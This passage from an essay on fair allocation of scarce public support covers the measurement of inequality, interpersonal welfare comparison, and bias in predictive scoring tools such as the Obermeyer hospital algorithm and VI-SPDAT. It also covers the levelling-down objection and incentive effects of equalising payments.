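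With only two candidates, a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that if both received support, the poorer one would still have no more than the richer one. Then giving the place to the poorer candidate always produces the smaller gap, however unequal the gains, because giving it to the richer one would leave one person with the lowest of the four possible holdings and the other with the highest. This argument uses only the order of holdings, so it works on an ordinal scale. It does not apply to D and E, because D would have 8 with support and E only 4. With more candidates, the agency also has to consider how far each of them is from everyone else, so order alone is no longer enough.

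Kuppler and colleagues' condition therefore applies in full when an agency tries to minimise inequality among people who would gain different amounts. People in most real training schemes probably do gain different amounts, as the Swiss estimates suggest, so an agency can't easily avoid the condition by assuming equal effects.

### The index problem

If one candidate has more savings and another has a more secure tenancy, an agency can't rank their resources until it decides how much security is worth. This is the index problem. Giving everyone identical bundles would avoid it only until people traded, so the usual answer is to measure resources in money, because a pound is the same amount whoever holds it and market prices supply weights for different goods. But opportunities and safety have no clear price, so anyone who wants to include them needs a measure besides money.

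Rawls proposed an index of primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, which he presumed every rational person would want. Such a list specifies what to count but not how much weight each item should get. The agency needs no weights when one candidate has less of everything on the list, but it has to choose them when one has less income and the other has fewer opportunities.

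Ronald Dworkin's solution derives prices from people's own preferences. He imagined an auction in which everyone has equal means of payment and bidding continues until nobody prefers another person's bundle of resources to their own, a condition called the envy test. Because each person judges the bundles by their own preferences, the test doesn't require comparing people's well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality, the auction also provides a measure of equality, because the resources devoted to one person's life are valued by how important they are to others.

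An allocation can pass the envy test and still give people unequal resources by this measure. Suppose an agency has two flats. The smaller one is in the city centre and would rent for £900 on the open market, and the larger one is on the outskirts and would rent for £600. If one household prefers the centre and the other prefers the space, the agency can give each its favourite and neither will envy the other. But other households would pay more for the flat in the centre, so the household living there is using more resources. In an auction with equal budgets, the household on the outskirts would have £300 more left to spend.

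The envy test is also hard to use for scarce support. When two jobseekers want one training place, the one who misses out will prefer the other's share, however the agency allocates it. If the agency holds a lottery with equal chances, neither envies the other until the draw. In its simple form, the test shows only whether an allocation passes or fails, so an agency can't use it to judge which of two unequal allocations is closer to equality.

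Sen objected to counting resources at all, because people differ in how well they can use them to do what they want. A wheelchair user and someone who walks easily can have the same income but very different freedom to get around town. Sen therefore proposed comparing capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to be well nourished or healthy, move about freely, or appear in public without shame. Capabilities fit the purpose of most public support better than income does. But someone still has to weigh health against mobility to produce a single figure, so the index problem remains, and capabilities are harder to price than resources.

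Agencies often keep income as the index and adjust it for household size. Suppose a person living alone has £1,000 a month and a family of four has £2,000. The single person is poorer by total income, but the family is poorer by income per head, at £500 per person. A common compromise divides income by the square root of household size, which gives £1,000 for both. The choice of adjustment therefore affects who comes first in a worst-off-first queue, even though the queue requires only a ranking of households.

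An adjustment for disability works similarly. Someone with £1,200 a month who has to spend £400 on extra transport and care would rank below someone with £900 and no such costs. This adjustment is fairly easy to justify because the costs are visible. Using the square root of household size is harder to justify, because it requires judging when a family of four is as well off as a person living alone, which means comparing well-being between people.

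### The dispute over comparing welfare

In 1935 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of different people's satisfaction have no scientific meaning. People's choices show what each of them prefers but not whether one person is more satisfied than another, because an economist could multiply all of one person's satisfaction figures by ten and still predict every choice that person makes. On this view, an economist who says that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one is making a value judgement.

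Roberts observes that most people can understand what it means for one person to be better off than another, but that it is harder to grasp what "three times as well off" would mean. Someone who accepts only the first kind of comparison could still rank people by well-being and help the worst-off first, but a Gini coefficient of well-being would make no sense to them.

John Harsanyi replied to the sceptics in 1955 with a thought experiment, which d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss alongside similar ideas from Kenneth Arrow and Rawls. An observer imagines that she is about to become some member of society, with that person's characteristics and circumstances, but doesn't know which one. She then asks whether she would rather be A in A's position or B in B's. Harsanyi added that people's preferences have causes, such as upbringing and personal traits. He thought that once the observer set aside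 differences in these causes, a basic preference common to all human beings would remain and settle the comparison.

This gives the comparison a meaning, but it doesn't show how an agency could find the answer. Two caseworkers might sincerely try the experiment and disagree about whether a lonely person with savings is better off than a sociable one with debts. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether the supposed common preference could prevent serious disagreements like this. Peter Hammond's version treats the comparison as the ethical judgement of whoever is choosing, rather than as a fact to be found. That concedes a good deal to Robbins, but the concession is less damaging for a public agency than for a science, since an agency has to make ethical judgements about who gets support anyway.

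Sen replied that comparisons can be useful without being complete. In his example, it isn't hard to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Sen formalised this by allowing each person's unit of well-being to vary within limits. Roberts describes the limits with a number b between 0 and 1, where each person's unit is worth at least b times anyone else's. If b is 1, gains are fully comparable, and as b approaches 0 they stop being comparable at all. The agency ranks one option above another only when that option has the larger total for every permitted set of units.

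For example, suppose an agency has one place for three candidates, and P would gain 6, Q 4 and R 1, each measured on their own scale. If b is 0.5, one person's unit may be worth anything from half to twice another's. R's gain is then worth between 0.5 and 2 on P's scale, so P should come before R, and by the same reasoning so should Q. But Q's gain is worth between 2 and 8 on P's scale, so the agency can't rank P and Q. It could rule out R and draw lots between the other two. If better evidence raised b to 0.8, Q's gain would be worth at most 5 on P's scale, and P would get the place.

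Roberts suggests a less cautious method, in which the agency assigns probabilities to the possible comparisons and ranks two options when one is very likely to be better. This produces more decisions, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### Whether comparing resources avoids the difficulty

An agency that accepts Robbins's argument could equalise resources instead of well-being. This works as long as the agency counts only something like money and treats everyone's money alike, because it then makes no claim about anybody's satisfaction. It stops working once the agency adjusts for household size or disability, because the agency then needs some account of why the same income does less for one person than for another.

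Roberts describes a way to make the adjustment from each person's own preferences. The agency picks a benchmark, such as good health, and estimates the income that would leave each person as well off at that benchmark as they are now. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness has £1,500 a month and would be equally satisfied with £1,100 and good health. Her adjusted income is £1,100. A healthy man's income of £1,300 needs no adjustment, so the agency counts him as better off than her, although he has less money.

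These figures are in pounds and have a true zero, so the agency can apply any inequality measure to them. But each person has compared only their own situations, and using £1,100 and £1,300 to compare two people involves, as Roberts puts it, "a degree of conjecture". Who counts as worse off can also depend on the benchmark. If the agency uses the illness as its benchmark, the woman's figure is £1,500. If the man would need only £1,400 to put up with the same illness, he now counts as worse off.

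D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the figures an observer compares could be an index of primary goods or capabilities rather than a measure of satisfaction, with the observer assigning each person a value according to what seems desirable for society. An agency can openly defend such an index as a public decision about what matters, and Robbins's objection does not apply to it. The requirements of scale still apply. For instance, if the index adds one point for each necessity a household lacks, it counts a home without heating the same as one without a phone, and the agency has to defend that choice before it calculates a Gini coefficient from the scores.

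## Whether the measures agencies use allow comparison

Even an agency with a defensible index of resources has to assign each candidate a value, and that value may be several steps removed from what the index describes. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* distinguishes four stages: what matters, the indicator the agency chooses to represent it, the value someone records, and the value a model predicts when nobody can record one in time. Moving from one stage to the next introduces bias if it changes the relative distances between candidates.

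### How the gap between two people changes

Suppose an agency wants to send cash to whichever of two households has the lower standard of living. Household M lives on resources worth £1,000 a month and household N on £1,400. The agency's indicator is cash income, which leaves out £300 of free childcare that N gets from relatives. It takes incomes from tax records, which miss the £300 that N earns from odd jobs. If it has no recent records, it predicts income from district and household size, which are the same for both households.

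| Stage | M | N | Who looks poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of living | £1,000 | £1,400 | M, by £400 |
| Cash income | £1,000 | £1,100 | M, by £100 |
| Recorded income | £1,000 | £800 | N, by £200 |
| Predicted income | £900 | £900 | Neither |

A competent agency might take any of these steps, and some agencies have taken similar ones. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect welfare fraud but used inaccuracies in claims as its indicator, which also counts honest mistakes. In the United States, a probation panel that uses re-arrests to measure reoffending will overstate the gap between Black and White people, because the police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people who have reoffended to the same extent. Predictions can also become outdated. If employers stopped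 discriminating against women, a model trained on older records would still predict poor job prospects for them.

Distortions carry forward into later stages unless they cancel out. Early distortions are also the hardest to find, because an agency can compare its predictions with its records but usually has no data on people's true standards of living to check those records against.

### Medical spending as a measure of illness

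Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. It used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

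The researchers used 2013 to 2015 scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to compare people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses could understate illness among people who see doctors less often, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

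The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending had to understate Black patients' illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and distrust of doctors.

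To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only what each one predicted. For each model, they then looked at the 3% of the remaining patients it ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
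| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illness, which a hospital cannot know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

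Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What has changed since 2019

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change was experimental, and at the time the researchers hoped to build it into a later version.

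An agency that has only spending data can still improve its ranking by leaving information out. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one spent more last year because she found it easier to see specialists. She will probably spend more next year too, but she is no more likely to be ill. Including past spending improves a prediction of spending but can worsen a prediction of illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, dropping a variable improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other variables held fixed, it is associated with higher values of the stand-in and lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse.

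A test of the idea used the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which were designed to resemble their original data. One model predicted future costs from 150 variables, and another predicted them without past costs, age, sex or race. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and enrolled more Black patients.

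Other researchers have worked on detecting a bad target before an agency uses it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study of a method called AEquity, used 1,024 of the same patient records to identify which of three outcomes was least biased. The method can choose only among outcomes already recorded.

Coston's test checks whether an algorithm predicts a legitimate stand-in better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. In a university admissions example, the test showed that the algorithm predicted the stand-in better than it predicted gender, but did not show this for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it shows only that the algorithm predicts the stand-in better than the quantity the tester chose. A model could predict patients' costs far better than it predicts their race and still understate Black patients'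 illness.

In 2024 the US health department extended its anti-discrimination rules to tools that support decisions about patients, including those used to predict risk or allocate resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination*. Providers had until May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that a reorganisation of the department had left its enforcement plans unclear.

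### What calibration can establish

The comparison of costs at equal scores is a test of calibration. Write R for the score, Y for the outcome and A for the group. A score is calibrated across groups a and b if, for every value r,

E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r, A = b),

that is, if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. This is a statistical form of interpersonal comparability. If a score of 30 goes with an average income of £900 among tenants and £1,200 among homeowners, an agency can't use it to say that a tenant and a homeowner are equally poor. If the score is calibrated, it can say so about the groups' averages, though not about any particular pair of people.

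Whether calibration makes scores comparable depends on what Y, the predicted outcome, stands for. The hospital algorithm was close to calibrated when Y was cost and badly miscalibrated when Y was the number of chronic conditions. Calibration makes predictions only as comparable as the records they are meant to predict. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* about outcomes that reflect past discrimination, such as police decisions about who has violated parole. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further, arguing that a conventional check of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure. That seems too pessimistic, since comparing scores with illness did reveal the problem, although somebody first had to collect the data on illness and think of making the comparison.

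### Vulnerability scores for homeless people

Many American communities have ranked homeless people for housing with a survey called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). It asks about people's history of homelessness, income, use of emergency services, and physical and mental health. According to the Housing Studies Association's *Racial equity demands bespoke homeless assessments*, people who score 0 to 3 get no housing assistance, those who score 4 to 8 are eligible for temporary help, and those who score 9 to 17 are eligible for permanent housing. One more "yes" answer can therefore decide whether someone is considered for permanent housing.

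The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reports that Black people in Los Angeles tend to get lower scores, although they made up about 30% of the county's homeless population in 2022 but only 9% of its residents. The county's homelessness agency acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in the assessment and brought in outside researchers.

A gap in average scores doesn't prove that the survey is biased. If discrimination in housing and work pushes otherwise healthy people into homelessness, Black people in shelters might really have fewer health problems on average than White people there. Black people might instead be just as vulnerable but less willing to tell a stranger about addiction or mental illness. Checking calibration could help to separate these explanations, because under the second, Black people would fare worse afterwards than White people with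 the same score.

The available evidence casts doubt on whether the scores predict much for anyone. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* reports that, among 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016, total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. But if people with high scores got the best housing, the housing may have prevented the returns that their scores would otherwise have predicted. Returns to services are also an imperfect measure of homelessness, since they miss anyone who sleeps in a car or leaves the area. Petry, Hill and colleagues, who compared scores with returns across 16 communities, caution that administrative data of this kind can't provide a formal test of validity.

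Reliability, meaning whether repeated assessments give consistent scores, is a separate problem. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) summarises a study that found limits to the reliability of the survey and related tools. If two assessors can give the same person an 8 and a 9, a one-point difference between two people is weak evidence of who is more vulnerable.

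A small distortion in scores also creates a larger relative gap between groups when places are scarcer. Suppose two groups are equally vulnerable, but one group's scores are 0.3 standard deviations too low. If scores are normally distributed, a cut-off that admits 50% of the correctly scored group admits 38% of the other. A stricter cut-off that admits 2.3% of the correctly scored group admits 1.1% of the other. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to about one, but people in the correctly scored group go from being 1.3 times as likely to get a place to more than twice as likely. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* shows that, under a strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as support becomes scarcer.

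### Household consumption scores

Cash programmes that can't verify incomes often estimate a household's consumption instead. The agency surveys a sample of households in detail, fits a formula linking their consumption to things an official can easily check, such as the roof, livestock and household size, and applies the formula to everyone else.

The formula can be right on average and still overestimate consumption for some types of household and underestimate it for others. Suppose it assigns a consumption of £60 a week per person to a retired couple and a young family with similar houses. The couple may have bought their house when they were earning, and now live on much less. If retired people with this score actually consume £50 and young families £70, the score is right on average, provided the two groups are equally common, but it hides a £20 gap between them. The agency can check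 for such gaps using the survey, which records actual consumption for the sample.

Calibrating the formula for each household type would correct the prediction but not the choice of indicator. The agency would still need to justify an adjustment for household size before it could say that equal scores mean equal living standards.

### Why predicted holdings look too equal

Predictions leave out much of the variation between people. Write a person's real holding as y = ŷ + ε, where ŷ is the prediction and ε is the error. If the errors are independent of the predictions, the variances add up:

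Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(ε).

R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, is 1 − Var(ε)/Var(y). Substituting the first equation into this gives

R² = Var(ŷ)/Var(y).

The predictions have only R² times the true variance, so their standard deviation is √R² times the true one. That is about 39% of the true standard deviation when R² is 0.15, and about 71% when R² is 0.5.

Suppose monthly incomes average £1,000 with a standard deviation of £300, and a model predicts them with an R² of 0.15. The predictions have a standard deviation of £116. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the real Gini coefficient is 0.17 and the predicted one is 0.07. An agency that calculated inequality from its predictions would greatly underestimate how much it had to correct. For the same reason, a poverty map that predicts average consumption in each village would make villages look more alike than they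 are.

Poor people's predictions are even closer to the mean than the overall spread suggests. Under the same assumptions, a person's prediction is on average only R² times as far from the mean as their real income. People who have £600, which is £400 below the mean, get an average prediction of £940. This is consistent with calibration, because people with a prediction of £940 do have £940 on average, though many have much more and some have much less.

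This is a severe problem for a strict egalitarian. Suppose the agency had enough cash to bring everyone's predicted income to the same level. The payments would remove the variation the model predicts but not its errors, so 85% of the variance in actual incomes would remain. Their standard deviation would fall from £300 to £277, while the agency's figures would show perfect equality.

An analyst who wants only the overall level of inequality can restore the spread by adding random errors of the right size to the predictions. This makes each individual's figure less accurate, so it does not help in choosing recipients. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of predictions. A model that fits quirks of its training data can make predictions that are too spread out, and the agency should check for this using data from people not included in the training.

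Shrinkage matters most for a ranking when it differs between groups. Suppose salaried households and casual-work households have the same real distribution of incomes, with a mean of £1,000 and a standard deviation of £300. About 16% of each group has less than £700. The model's R² is 0.5 for salaried households, whose records are good, and 0.15 for casual-work households. If the agency pays everyone with a predicted income below £700, it pays 7.9% of salaried households and 0.5% of casual-work households. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet salaried households are 16 times as likely to receive the money.

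### How errors should fall on people

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* proposes a standard called error fairness, under which prediction errors must be statistically independent of every characteristic of the candidates, observed or not. The paper argues against checking only legally protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. If a model systematically underrated left-handed people, for instance, they would lose support every time an agency used it, and the algorithm would in effect have created a new disadvantaged group.

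The proposed test uses people whose data played no part in training. The agency calculates each person's error, regresses the errors on all the observed characteristics, and checks the R². A low R² is good because it means the characteristics explain little of the variation in the errors.

This test would miss the problem with casual workers if it were applied to signed errors. Their errors are larger than those of salaried households, but the errors average zero in both groups, so knowing a household's type doesn't help predict its signed error, and the R² is zero. Repeating the regression with squared errors would reveal the difference. The paper leaves the choice of error measure open and suggests mutual information, a broader measure of statistical dependence, as an alternative.

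No realistic system can fully meet the standard. If motivation affects people's chances of work and the model has no data on it, motivated people will get predictions that are too low. The paper accepts this and treats error fairness as something to aim for. Even so, shrinkage means that errors can't be neutral between rich and poor, because it makes the people who most need the support look less poor than they are. In the example with an R² of 0.15, the prediction is on average £340 too high for someone with £600 and £340 too low for someone with £1,400.

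Equalising one kind of error can also prevent an agency from equalising another. Loftus and colleagues discuss equalised odds, which requires the model to identify the same share of the people who will stay unemployed in each group. They report proofs that equalised odds conflicts with calibration unless the predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in each group.

Hertweck and colleagues ask more narrowly whether departures from the ideal distribution follow social groups. In one of their examples, all the students deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to every member of a small minority. The grades are nearly equal overall, but every departure from equality falls on that group. An agency also needs to check individuals, because an unequal allocation can pass the group check, as in the example of two women and two men. If the two checks conflict, the agency could first rule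 out systems with a group pattern and then choose the most equal of the rest.

The individual standard is better justified, because a casual worker whom a model overlooks loses just as much whether or not the law protects her group. Hertweck and colleagues offer a more practical check, because an agency can compare groups but can't test every characteristic. An agency can combine the two by comparing groups for which the model is likely to fail, and by adding household type or form of employment to the protected characteristics.

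Neither approach works if the agency measures errors against a record that poorly reflects need. In the hospital study, a comparison of predicted and actual costs would have found that Black patients at the median score cost only 3% more than White patients with the same score. But at the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

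## Levelling down, incentives and responsibility

Even with perfect data on every candidate, an agency would still have to decide whether it ought to minimise inequality. Kuppler and colleagues list three reasons to reject strict egalitarianism. It can favour an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. It weakens the reward for work, and it obliges society to keep supporting people who waste what they receive.

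### The levelling-down objection

Suppose an agency can leave two people with 1 and 10, or leave both with 1. The second allocation is perfectly equal, so a strict egalitarian should choose it, although the first person gains nothing and the second loses 9. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, named this the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even if a natural disaster removes it by destroying everything the better-off own beyond what the poorest have, and nobody gains.

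The levelling down objection is that equality which helps nobody has nothing good about it. This goes further than the complaint that making people poorer for the sake of equality is wrong, which egalitarians can accept if they also care about how well people's lives go.

An agency can level down by leaving support unused, without destroying anything. If three people hold 3 each and one indivisible place would raise any of them by 4, using it leaves them with 7, 3 and 3, a Gini of 0.21. Leaving it empty keeps the Gini at 0. The same can happen when people start out unequal. D and E held 2 and 3, and the place would have raised D by 6 or E by 1. Giving it to E produced a gap of 2, but leaving it empty would have kept the gap at 1. With two people, leaving the place empty is more equal than giving it to the poorer one whenever it would raise her by more than twice the gap between them. Flats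 and training courses are large benefits, and eligibility rules tend to select people with similar means, so this condition could often be met.

It happens less often if the agency measures inequality across the whole population. With eight other people who hold 8 each, leaving the place empty is the least equal option, with a Gini of 0.13, compared with 0.12 if E gets the place and 0.06 if D does.

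### What the full-use condition can and can't prevent

The usual remedy for levelling down is the full-use condition, which requires handing out every place. If every candidate would gain something from a place, two allocations that meet this condition can differ only in who gets the places. Moving from one to the other always makes somebody better off and somebody else worse off, so neither levels down relative to the other.

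The agency can still give up large gains. Suppose two people hold 5 each, and a unit of support is worth 1 to the first and 6 to the second. Giving it to the first leaves them with 6 and 5, while giving it to the second leaves them with 5 and 11. The inequality-minimising agency chooses the first person, for a gain of 1, whereas a coin toss would produce an average gain of 3.5. The agency would make the same choice if the unit were worth 600 to the second person. Neither person started out poorer, so the priority view gives no reason for this choice, and its only purpose is to stop the second person from getting ahead.

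It would also be the same if the unit were worth only 0.01 to the first. If it were worth nothing to her, the agency could satisfy the full-use condition by giving it to her anyway, which would in effect be levelling down. A better condition rules out any allocation if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Economists call the remaining allocations Pareto-optimal. This condition also handles support that does harm, such as the Swiss job-search assistance, because leaving a harmful place empty is better for the person who would have filled it.

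But the new condition makes the result depend on differences too small for any agency to estimate. If the unit is worth nothing to the first person, the second gets it and gains 6, but if it is worth 0.01 to the first person, the first gets it and the second gains nothing.

### Equality as one value among several

One reply accepts that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect and denies that this is absurd. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a world where half the people are blind with one where everyone is. He thinks the second is better in one respect, because it is less unfair, but he doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other ideals also have terrible implications if people pursue nothing else. Someone who cared only about total well-being would torture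 an innocent person to bring tiny benefits to enough others, but few people conclude that well-being doesn't matter.

Temkin traces the objection's force to the principle that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. In his main counterexample, the most evil murderers live better lives than the kindest saints. This seems wrong given what each group deserves, even though the murderers' good fortune harms neither the saints nor themselves. He adds that most defenders of priority also reject the principle, because they think the value of an outcome depends on who receives a benefit as well as on the benefit's size.

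The example of the saints shows that the levelling-down objection can't rest on that principle alone. It doesn't show that equality can be good without being good for anyone, and someone could accept the example and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Parfit found the objection forceful but not decisive.

If equality is one value among several, the agency needs a rule for trading it against the others. For two people with holdings a and b, a simple version is

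V = a + b − k|a − b|,

where the agency chooses the allocation with the highest V, and k sets how much the gap counts.

| Value of k | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Maximises the total, as under efficiency |
| Between 0 and 1 | Trades the total against the gap, and never levels down |
| 1 | Raises the lower holding as far as possible, as under the difference principle |
| Above 1 | Sometimes levels down |

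This is because an extra unit for the richer person adds 1 to the total and 1 to the gap, which changes V by 1 − k, so V rises when k is below 1. The agency then prefers an outcome of 1 and 10 to one of 1 and 1, gives the unit worth 6 to the second person, and gives D the place ahead of E. It also no longer needs a full-use condition, as long as support helps whoever gets it.

Parfit similarly distinguished strong egalitarians, who think a more unequal outcome can be worse overall even when it is worse for nobody, from moderates, who think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases. Moderates can still make large sacrifices for equality, though some people dismiss their view as trivial. For example, a moderate may prefer 100 and 200 to 100 for both people, because nobody loses, and yet prefer 100 for both to 70 and 200, although the total is 70 lower. In the formula, any k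 between about 0.54 and 1 produces both preferences.

With this solution, the agency gives up strict equality, because it allows inequality for the sake of a larger total.

### Equality as a duty

Another reply is that equality concerns how people should treat one another. Parfit calls this view deontic egalitarianism and contrasts it with the telic view, on which inequality makes the world worse. Deontic egalitarians don't have to say that a disaster which levels everyone down does any good. They can say that people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down.

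The two views can imply different duties for a public agency. In one of Parfit's examples, we are about to share something out equally when a gust of wind scatters it unevenly. On the telic view, the inequality is bad whatever caused it, so there is a reason to correct it. On some deontic views, the duty to share equally applies only when someone does the sharing, so it does not apply to what the wind did. The telic view leads more naturally to equal outcomes, whereas an agency that held such a deontic view would owe candidates equal treatment, by equal shares or a lottery, but would have no duty to correct differences in what they already had.

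The distinction also affects what an agency should do after a prediction error. If equal division matters only because it avoids favouritism, an agency that made an honest mistake has nothing to put right. If people are entitled to equal shares, the agency should compensate those who got less.

A third group holds that equality has value only in some settings. Temkin describes this position but does not adopt it, and the philosopher Andrew Williams suggested calling it conditional egalitarianism. For example, equality might matter when it benefits someone but have no value when everyone is blind. An agency that took this view would exclude every allocation that levels down and choose the most equal of the rest. This is the two-step rule with the Pareto condition, so it has the same problem with tiny benefits.

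All of these replies assume that the inequality harms nobody. But giving someone a training place sometimes harms other candidates, because they may compete for the same jobs. If a place raises one person's holding from 3 to 7 but lowers two others' from 3 to 2, leaving it empty protects the other two and is not levelling down. The agency should therefore predict the effects on competitors before it decides that an unused place is a waste.

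### Levelling down in fair machine learning

Developers can level down by accident when they make a model satisfy a group parity measure. Suppose a cancer-screening model detects 80% of cancers in one group of patients and 60% in another. A developer who requires equal detection rates can meet that requirement by lowering the first group's rate to 60%. More cancers in the first group then go undetected, and nobody in the second is better off.

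Mittelstadt and colleagues found that many current fairness measures achieve parity by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served.

They propose minimum rates instead. The developer would require the model to detect at least, say, 80% of cancers in every group, which the developer can only achieve by raising the rate for the second group. Unless the model improves, this reduces accuracy, because doctors have to follow up patients in that group at lower risk scores, and more healthy people will have unnecessary tests.

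Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that parity has no moral value in itself. In one example, tumours are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients. A perfectly accurate model would violate demographic parity, and a hospital could restore it only by misdiagnosing people. In another, a model is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% for the minority, and the only way to equalise the figures is to make it less accurate for the majority. He sees no reason to do either. He also doubts that egalitarians should want to defend parity, because they care about how people's whole lives go, while a parity measure counts lowering a disadvantaged group's figures as no worse than lowering a privileged group's.

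Defenders of parity can reply that it is a deontic requirement, so they need not claim that a less accurate diagnosis improves anything. They object that the same institution serves one group worse than another, perhaps because it collected less data about that group, and this is a reason to collect more. But Thomsen questions whether we have any reason to equalise, so calling parity a duty doesn't answer the objection. Defenders must also say that the duty applies only when meeting it would benefit someone. Parity then requires much the same as minimum rates in the screening example.

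Better cancer screening can reduce missed cases for everyone, but an agency with 20 support places and 100 candidates will turn away 80 of them whatever model it uses. Thomsen makes this point about a university with 100 places, where retraining the model changes who misses out but not how many. Imposing parity therefore moves places from some people to others, which may be unjust but isn't levelling down.

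Minimum rates are also harder to guarantee when support is scarce. Suppose 20 women and 20 men among the candidates would stay unemployed for a year without support. With 20 places, no model can select more than half of each group, even with perfect predictions. An agency therefore has to check a minimum rate against its budget before setting it.

### What equalising does to the reward for work

Kuppler and colleagues state the incentive objection as a prediction that if everyone ends up with the same regardless of what they contribute, people will produce less, and eventually there will be less for everybody.

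To see how strong the incentive is, take the agency with 5 units of money for A, B and C, who hold 2, 4 and 1. It pays 2 to A and 3 to C, and everyone has 4. If A earns 1 more, bringing A and C up to B's level costs only 4, and the agency splits the remaining unit equally, so everyone has 4.33. A therefore keeps only a third of the extra unit. If the agency equalises n people's holdings, each of them keeps 1/n of any extra earnings, which is a penny per pound with 100 people.

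If B earns 1 more, by contrast, she keeps all of it. She has 5, and the agency's money brings A and C up only to 4. The agency can pay people but can't tax them, so at this budget only the people it pays, who are the poorest, have a weak incentive to earn more.

The incentive objection also applies to other principles. When money is divisible and each unit raises a holding by one, the priority view gives the same payments as equal outcomes, so A would again keep a third. If the agency instead tops everyone up to a threshold of 3, A, who has 2, loses a full unit of payment for the first unit she earns, so she gains nothing. Equal shares don't reduce the reward for work, because the payment doesn't depend on earnings.

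An agency can also close only part of each gap. The table compares three ways of spending the 5 units.

| Rule | A, B and C afterwards | Gini | What A keeps of 1 extra unit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.67, 5.67, 2.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Close half of each gap | 3.83, 4.83, 3.33 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Close the gaps completely | 4, 4, 4 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Whether the weaker incentive outweighs the greater equality depends on how people respond. If A and C both halved their earnings under full equalising, each would have 3.25 after receiving the 5 units. C would still have more than the 2.67 she would have under equal shares, but A would have less than her 3.67. If both stopped earning, each would have 2.5, so C would also be slightly worse off than under equal shares. In this example, C, the poorest person, therefore gains from full equalising unless the response is extreme, but A,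 the next poorest, can lose from a moderate one.

Evidence that cash doesn't stop people working would not settle the question. Households in the Kenyan cash trial received a sum that didn't shrink if they earned more. A trial like this can show what people do when they have more money, but not what they do when they lose 67p or 99p of each extra pound they earn. The size of the loss matters, so an agency should test a payment that falls with earnings before adopting one. It should also count administrative costs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality lists alongside the effect of redistribution on incentives.

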